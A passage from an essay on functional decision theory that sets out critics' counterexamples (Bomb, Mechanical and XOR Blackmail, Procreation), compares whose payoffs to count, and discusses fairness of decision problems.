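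She can correct herself because the habit affects only choices among four things. She can compare her present rule with one other rule and see which would make her richer, but if she compares exactly four rules, she may pick the wrong one because its name comes first. Yudkowsky thinks a CDT agent has a similar blind spot after the predictor has left, when the agent believes it is too late to change his rule or to become someone who believes otherwise.

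Yudkowsky tries to weaken the feeling of absurdity by raising the stakes. In his example, a black hole is heading for Earth. Box A holds a device with a 5% chance of deflecting it, and box B holds either nothing or a device with a 99% chance. He suspects that some convinced two-boxers would be tempted to take only box B, and suggests that they would then pay more attention to the outcome and less to their idea of rationality. High stakes can also strengthen the feeling of absurdity, as in the Bomb case (covered in the next section), where the agent can see that following the theory will kill her.

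Even after describing the end of the world, he admits that there is "still something appealing" about not acting as if we control what we cannot affect. He thinks that one-boxers can feel this appeal too, and he expects any theory that matches Gloria's decisions to be counterintuitive in places. He compares learning such a theory to learning that space is curved, even though our brains evolved to treat it as flat.

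The comparison with physics also suggests a reply to Yudkowsky, because physicists gave up flat space on the basis of measurements, and decision theory has no measurements of what is rational. Its evidence is largely judgments about cases, such as the judgment that a woman with the gene for throat abscesses should chew gum. Yudkowsky relies on such judgments too, and he concedes that his paper is "hardly free" of arguments from the apparent folly of a decision. He also accepts that people can assess a new theory only with the intuitions they already have. A critic may therefore ask why the intuition that rich agents must be doing something right should count for more than the intuition that nobody should throw away $1,000.

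Yudkowsky would answer that outcomes give us a standard independent of our feelings about particular choices. However, we first have to decide whose outcomes to compare. In Gibbard and Harper's story, players disposed to leave the $1,000 do much better overall than players disposed to take it. But of the 10,000 players who found a million, the 100 who took the $1,000 finished richest.

Abby's case does not settle which comparison is right. She would have been better off on average if she had chosen differently in her actual situation. Someone who pays Nesov's predictor knows that paying leaves her $100 worse off in her actual situation. She is better off only on an average that includes a coin-toss result she already knows did not happen.

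## Cases where following the theory means accepting a known harm

An agent who pays Nesov's predictor loses only $100. Critics of FDT have devised problems in which an agent who follows the theory loses far more and knows this before she chooses. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020), published in a philosophy journal, presented FDT as a theory that escapes the counterexamples to both CDT and EDT.

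In the worked examples of the 2017 paper, an FDT agent uses an observation only to pick which output to vary, such as her response to a full box rather than to an empty one. She does not use it to revise her beliefs about the world. A TDT agent does, so we have to check separately whether she accepts the same harms.

### Bomb

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines the last person in the universe. She has a happy life, and nobody will ever predict her actions again. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty and costs $100 to take.

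A predictor who died long ago put the bomb in Left after simulating her choice. The predictor's rule was to plant a bomb there if the simulation took Right and to leave the box empty if it took Left. Such predictions are wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. The predictor also left a note saying that it expected her to take Right.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100, while an FDT agent takes Left. She supposes her reasoning yields "Left", concludes that the simulation would also have chosen Left, and so imagines a box with no bomb.

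MacAskill does not specify what the simulated person saw, and a commenter on his post points out that this matters. If she saw an empty box, she took Left for free, as anyone would. The predictor then expects everyone to take Left and plants a bomb only by mistake. An agent's response to a bomb makes no difference to the prediction, so an FDT agent who sees one pays $100, and there is no dispute. The version in *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* removes the ambiguity by making the prediction about what she would do on seeing a bomb. Her response then affects what she is likely to find:

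| Her response to seeing a bomb | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Takes Left** | No bomb, loses nothing | Bomb, burns to death |
| **Takes Right** | Bomb, pays $100 | No bomb, loses nothing |

Let *V* be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. Before the prediction, the expected losses are:

- takes Left: *V* / 10²⁴
- takes Right: almost exactly $100

Taking Left is better unless *V* exceeds $10²⁶ ($100 × 10²⁴). If she values her life at $10 million, the risk costs her about a thousandth of a trillionth of a cent. But once she sees the bomb, taking Left costs her *V* for certain, while taking Right costs her $100.

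### Guaranteed payoffs

MacAskill thinks FDT violates Guaranteed Payoffs, a rule he believes every plausible theory should respect. Under this rule, an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. She does not need a theory of expected utility to do this, because she has no uncertainty about the outcomes.

MacAskill responds to the objection that nobody should be completely certain of what she observes. He answers that an agent's evidence may count as certain for her, and that a similar rule for near-certainty would work just as well. In his view, taking Left is much less plausible than even the worst recommendation anyone has derived from CDT or EDT.

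In a reply to the post, Abram Demski, who defends updateless theories, denies that the choice is bizarre. He judges a choice by the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent observes anything. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, which implies that things could have gone differently. Demski thinks anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to explain how agents get into it, and that we should evaluate agents over that whole process. Over that whole process, an agent disposed to take Left almost always survives and keeps her $100.

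MacAskill objects that judging choices by an agent's earlier probabilities would make agents ignore what they learn. Suppose he used to think he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. By his earlier probabilities, avocado is still the better choice. Demski replies that the best plan by those probabilities is to taste both and choose the one he likes more, so an updateless agent would also choose hummus. This answers the sandwich example but not Bomb, where the best plan requires the agent to do something that is worse for her in the situation she is in.

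Some defenders compare the agent facing the bomb to a gambler who takes a bet at excellent odds and loses. His loss does not show that he was foolish to bet. But the gambler can't withdraw his stake after the dice have landed, and the agent can still take Right. The comparison would be closer if, before the prediction, she had signed a contract that forced her to take Left. CDT would have favoured signing it if she valued her life at less than $10²⁶.

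A better reply is that Guaranteed Payoffs also implies that Parfit's hitchhiker should not pay. She is safe in the city, knows exactly what paying will cost, and gains nothing by it. Anyone who thinks she should pay must therefore reject the principle or find an exception to it. MacAskill can accept this consequence, because he thinks it may be good to be a person who pays even if paying is the wrong act.

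Some of the example's force may also come from its horror. Suppose Left carries a fine of $1,000 instead of a bomb, and the predictor errs 1% of the time. Before the prediction, a disposition to take Left costs $10 on average, and a disposition to take Right costs $99. An FDT agent who sees the fine still takes Left and loses $900 more than she needed to. Many people will find this less shocking than burning to death, but it breaks the same principle.

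An agent might also take Left because she may be the simulation. If the simulated person also sees a bomb, the agent cannot tell which of the two she is, and if she is the simulation, taking Left would make the real box safe. The commenter who asked what the simulation sees doubts that this would persuade a selfish person. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, since the simulation ends either way, and if she is real, Left kills her. An updateless agent reasons differently because her preferences are about the whole history of the world, regardless of which person in it is her, so in effect she cares about her copies as much as herself.

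Another commenter responds that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes. That is true, but she made no such commitment, and the dispute is about what she should do without one.

### What a timeless agent does about the bomb

TDT predates Bomb by nine years, so we have to work out what it implies for the case from the formula. Bomb is closer to Transparent Newcomb than to counterfactual mugging, because what the agent sees depends on the output of her reasoning. If a TDT agent recalculates everything downstream of that output, including what she sees, she supposes that the box would be empty if her output were "Left", so she takes Left. If she holds fixed what she sees, she pays $100. Yudkowsky could hardly say that she recalculates what she sees when she pays Parfit's driver but not when she faces the bomb.

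Updating complicates this, though, because seeing the bomb may be evidence that the predictor made a mistake. If the agent thinks she is equally likely to take either option, the chance of a mistake stays at one in a trillion trillion. But if she is certain that she will take Left, she must conclude from the bomb that the prediction was wrong. If she keeps this belief fixed while comparing her possible outputs, she will think that "Left" leads to a bomb and that "Right" leads to no bomb and a $100 charge, so she will prefer Right. Once she expects to take Right, however, the bomb is what a correct predictor would have placed, so she will again think that a mistake is unlikely and that taking Left would cost her nothing.

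An FDT agent avoids this circle because she does not revise the probability of a mistake. A TDT agent can avoid it only if she varies her output before forming any firm view of what it will be, as Yudkowsky describes, and she then takes Left. So TDT probably gives the same verdict as FDT, but the 2010 formula gives weaker support for taking Left than for leaving the $1,000 in Transparent Newcomb, where a one-boxer expects to see a full box.

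### Blackmail

Blackmail is a more familiar example, since real blackmailers try to guess who will pay. In Mechanical Blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. Nothing else can stop the program, so she starts it only if she predicts the victim will pay. The victim learns of the threat from a letter the program sends.

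CDT and EDT agents who receive the letter pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she targets them. An FDT agent refuses to pay, so a blackmailer who predicts perfectly never sends that agent a letter.

Now suppose that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of the people who would refuse. The expected losses before she makes her prediction are:

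- would pay: $1,000
- would refuse: 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900

An FDT agent still refuses, even with the letter in her hand and even though she knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her. She loses $1,000,000. If the error rate were above 0.1%, she would pay. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.011% as a rate at which she pays, but by their own figures it should be 0.11%.)

Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* gives a starker version, in which someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay but not infallible, and the victim is certain he will never be in a similar position again, so he has no reputation to protect. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse are less likely to face such demands.

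An FDT agent refuses to pay only if the blackmailer is extraordinarily reliable. If ruin costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer targets everyone who would pay, refusing has a lower expected cost than paying the $1 only if the blackmailer mistakenly targets fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. With an ordinary blackmailer, an FDT agent would pay. Schwarz's objection still applies to the cases where the agent would refuse.

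Schwarz objects that the victim cannot choose not to have received the demand. A defender quoted by a reader in the comments replies that the person considering the demand may be only a hypothetical version of the victim, in the blackmailer's mind. On this view, his decision settles whether he is real. If he pays, he is almost certainly real, and if he refuses, he is probably only a possibility that the blackmailer considered and rejected. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. This seems right. The defender needs the weaker claim that the victim's reasoning also determines what the blackmailer expected, but Schwarz does not think this is relevant once the demand has arrived.

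Schwarz also suggests that a CDT agent could deter blackmailers by being proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, since blackmailers who know he will refuse to pay will leave him alone. Schwarz says that to succeed in a world like ours, he would design a CDT agent who cares about other people. This would not help a purely selfish agent in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise. His solution changes what the agent wants, however, while a defender of FDT is asking how an agent should pursue the aims she already has. Someone who would rather keep her money than her pride would have to give up that preference to use it.

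As in Bomb, a TDT agent's decision depends on whether she treats what she has observed as settled. Her reasoning affects whether the letter arrives, so she refuses to pay if she recalculates whether it would have arrived, and she pays if she takes its arrival as given.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that refusing to pay in real life, with the letter in hand, is an odd conclusion, but they deny that refusing is a mistake. They allow that enough such oddness might justify predicting that FDT will do badly on some fair problem nobody has thought of yet. They answer the charge that an FDT agent is deluded about what she can control by saying that a CDT agent in a deterministic world is in a similar position, since he compares several acts when only one is possible for him. Schwarz grants that calling a choice insane is not much of an argument, and that neither side can prove its judgment from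 premises the other accepts.

### Procreation

In another case from Schwarz's post, which involves no predictor, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that having one would make his life miserable, but he would rather live miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT.

An FDT agent deciding whether to have a child supposes that the theory's output is "no child". His father would then probably have decided against a child too, and the agent would never have been born. So he has a child and is miserable. A CDT agent with the same father takes his own existence for granted, has no child and lives well.

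Some invented numbers make the reasoning clearer. Let a good life be worth 100, a miserable one 10 and non-existence 0, and suppose there is a 95% chance that the father's choice matches the son's. The FDT agent calculates:

- child: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- no child: 0.05 × 100 = 5

He therefore has the child. The CDT agent compares 10 with 100 and does not.

In Bomb and blackmail, an agent who accepts the risk of harm usually gains something, such as $100 or freedom from threats. Here, every FDT agent who faces the choice ends up miserable. Schwarz says he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which they do better than CDT agents.

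A commenter on his post tries to supply one. If people who reason this way have children, their sons are more likely to exist, so FDT does better when we count everyone who might have been born. But the average then has to include people who never exist, each with a score of zero. We can compare a person's prospects before and after a prediction because she exists at both times, but before the father chooses, no son exists whose prospects could be good or bad.

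The same commenter argues that the story is inconsistent if the match between generations is perfect. Every ancestor must have accepted misery because his father did, but the chain has to start with someone whose existence did not depend on such a choice. That ancestor would have had no reason to have children, so none of his descendants would exist. Schwarz replies that he meant the match to be imperfect, as in his other cases, and the objection no longer applies.

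A TDT agent who conditions on everything he knows conditions on the fact that he exists. If he holds this fixed, he has no child. If he recalculates it, as he would recalculate the contents of box B, he reasons like the FDT agent. It is less clear that he must recalculate here, because he can deny that he and his father performed the same computation. The output node in a TDT diagram belongs to a computation with particular starting conditions, and two people decades apart will rarely start from the same beliefs and desires. An FDT agent can make the same argument, since the 2017 formula also specifies the inputs. Schwarz's phrase "the exact same choice" rules out this reply, but it also makes the case much harder to find in real life.

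### When two processes count as the same reasoning

If an agent is to burn because the predictor ran her reasoning, it should be clear that the predictor did run it, and MacAskill argues that this is often unclear. Suppose that Scottish people tend to take one box and English people tend to take two, and a predictor fills box B according to nationality. The predictor has not simulated anyone, so an FDT agent takes both boxes, as a TDT agent does when the predictor relies on a gene.

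MacAskill thinks that most ways of predicting people are like this. If so, FDT recommends taking both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem. It then loses much of its original appeal, since the intuition for taking one box did not seem to depend on how the predictor works. A defender can accept FDT's recommendation and argue that the intuition does depend on this. Three of Yudkowsky's four friends took one box but chose vanilla in the soda trial, which suggests that at least some people care how the money comes to depend on the choice.

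MacAskill also doubts that a sharp line separates predictions from mere correlations. He imagines a physical process that both inclines people to take one box and leads to money in box B, and then changing it in small steps until it becomes a predictor who studies people and reasons about them. At some step an FDT agent must switch from taking two boxes to taking one, and he finds it implausible that such a tiny physical change could matter so much.

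Defenders answer that good decisions often change suddenly. A traveller comparing two hotels will switch when one becomes a penny cheaper. But the hotels are then almost equally good, so her choice hardly matters. In MacAskill's series, by contrast, one small step may change the estimated value of one-boxing relative to two-boxing by hundreds of thousands of dollars.

An agent who is unsure whether the contents of box B depend on her reasoning can avoid such a jump. Let *r* be her probability that they do, through a prediction that is 90% accurate, and suppose that otherwise the chance of a full box is the same whatever she chooses. Taking only box B is then better by $800,000 × *r* − $1,000, so she switches when *r* reaches 0.125%, where the two options are equally good. This works for an agent who does not know how the predictor operates, but not for one who knows every physical detail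 and still cannot say whether they amount to a prediction.

MacAskill's most general objection is that there may be no fact about which computation a physical object performs. He compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator gives the negative of each answer. If the sign means "positive" abroad, the two calculators do the same sums in different notation. MacAskill thinks we can choose either description, and that the same is true of an agent and her simulation.

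One can reply that the decision problem itself picks out the relevant description. The predictor treats some state of the simulation as "one box" and fills box B in response, so an agent can ask which of her choices corresponds to that state, whatever that state is called. This reply is persuasive for a simulation built to predict her, but less useful for Procreation, where the father was not trying to represent his son. The objection applies to TDT as much as to FDT, because an agent following either theory needs to know which processes share her output.

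### Whose results to compare

Both critics deny that FDT agents simply do better than others. Schwarz points out that who does better depends on which agents we compare and when. In the version of Mechanical Blackmail with a 0.09% error rate, people who would refuse to pay lose $900 on average, and people who would pay lose $1,000. But if we count only those who receive a letter, the refusers lose $1,000,000 each and the payers still lose $1,000.

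There are at least three ways to make the comparison. We can average over everyone before the prediction, or only over those who end up facing the choice. Or we can take a single agent who faces it, hold her circumstances fixed, and ask which act would leave her better off.

XOR Blackmail, another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, helps to separate the last two. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor learns whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay never have termites and those who refuse always do. Payers therefore look much better off, though paying doesn't affect whether a house has termites. If 1% of houses have termites, people disposed to pay lose $10,990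 on average and people disposed to refuse lose $10,000.

The three comparisons favour different choices:

| Problem | Everyone, before the prediction | Only those who face the choice | One agent, circumstances fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Newcomb's problem** | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| **Bomb** | Take Left | Take Right | Take Right |
| **Mechanical Blackmail** | Refuse | Pay | Pay |
| **XOR Blackmail** | Refuse | Pay | Refuse |
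| **Procreation** | Have a child | No child | No child |

(For Procreation, the "before" comparison starts before the father's choice and counts non-existence as zero.)

The left-hand column matches FDT's verdicts, the middle column EDT's, and the right-hand column CDT's. Each theory does best under the comparison that resembles its own way of weighing options. This is why MacAskill thinks it is circular to claim that FDT gets the most utility. The theories define an act's expected utility differently, so their supporters will disagree about who has maximized it.

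One-boxers who rely on the taunt "Why ain't you rich?" have to decide whose payoffs to compare. Comparing everyone who faces the choice favors one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but it also favors paying in XOR Blackmail, where paying gains them nothing. If they instead compare everyone before the prediction is made, they can refuse to pay in XOR Blackmail but have to take Left in Bomb. Causal theorists avoid both results by holding circumstances fixed, and accept that they will usually leave Newcomb's problem with $1,000.

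Schwarz agrees that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. He thinks a fairer test is which theory gives better results over a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, and he expects CDT to win by that test. He admits he can't prove this test is the right one. A defender of FDT will object that it ignores one of the main effects of an agent's reasoning, determining which problems she faces.

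CDT and EDT are supposed to say which acts are right. MacAskill suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are instead asking which procedure is best for an agent to run. A rule for judging acts need not be a good rule to follow. In chess, for example, whoever checkmates first wins, but a player does better to think about where to put her queen than to keep reminding herself of that rule. If FDT is meant as the best procedure to run, MacAskill thinks it is not a rival to CDT and EDT.

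FDT may not be the best procedure either, because which procedure is best depends on the world. In a country that burned FDT agents at the stake, any other theory would be better to have. MacAskill adds that nobody can do the calculations these theories require at every moment of the day, so the best procedure for a human would be a collection of rough rules. In reply to the argument about the beloved daughter, he says that a parent who does not know what is in her opaque box should hope she follows EDT or FDT, but a parent who has seen inside it should hope she follows CDT and takes both boxes.

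His own proposal is to evaluate everything, including acts, characters and rules, by its causal consequences. On this view, a good character leads a person to cooperate in certain situations even though cooperating is the wrong act. He can therefore admire the disposition that would have kept the bomb out of the box and still tell the agent to take Right. As in Weirich's defence of two-boxing, the agent has reason to want a disposition but also reason to avoid the act it leads to. Demski's standard gives her a single answer, but only if she accepts that the probabilities from before the prediction should determine what she does in front of the bomb.

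### Whether the cases are fair

Bomb and both forms of blackmail are fair by Arbital's definition, because the predictor responds to an agent's policy and not to her reasons for it. They are also fair in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense if an agent's behaviour "in the dilemma at hand" includes what she would do on seeing a bomb or letter that never appears. So defenders of FDT cannot easily dismiss these cases as rigged. Their better defence is that an agent who follows FDT does well in these cases when her prospects are assessed from before the prediction.

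The Bomb and blackmail problems are not strictly decision-determined in the 2010 sense, because an agent who would take Left or refuse to pay will probably never face the decision the predictor uses. A defender of TDT could use this to excuse an agent who burns, but then could not count the $100 that other such agents save as evidence for the theory.

Spencer and Wells's equal-opportunity requirement supports the critics. Everyone facing the bomb has the same two options with the same causal consequences, so if CDT agents survive and FDT agents do not, the difference comes from how they choose.

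Schwarz doubts that any neutral definition of fairness will help. If an outcome counts as depending on an agent's behaviour when her behaviour is evidence for it, EDT often does best. If the dependence must be causal, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because her winnings also depend on what somebody has already put in box B. He can vaguely see a reading on which FDT agents do better in many fair problems over the long run, but he thinks only a supporter of FDT would choose it.

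Procreation is the hardest of the three to classify. Every man who faces the choice is already alive, and those who have a child are miserable while those who don't live well. A causal theorist will therefore call the problem action-determined, the kind on which TDT is meant to agree with CDT. A defender of FDT will say that the payoffs differ between agents, because a man who reasons as his father did would probably not exist if that reasoning led to "no child". The father has the same role as the simulated agent in the 2012 box problem, whose choice fixed what a TDT player could win. We can't decide whether the problem treats both men alike without already knowing what would have happened if one of them had reasoned to a different conclusion.
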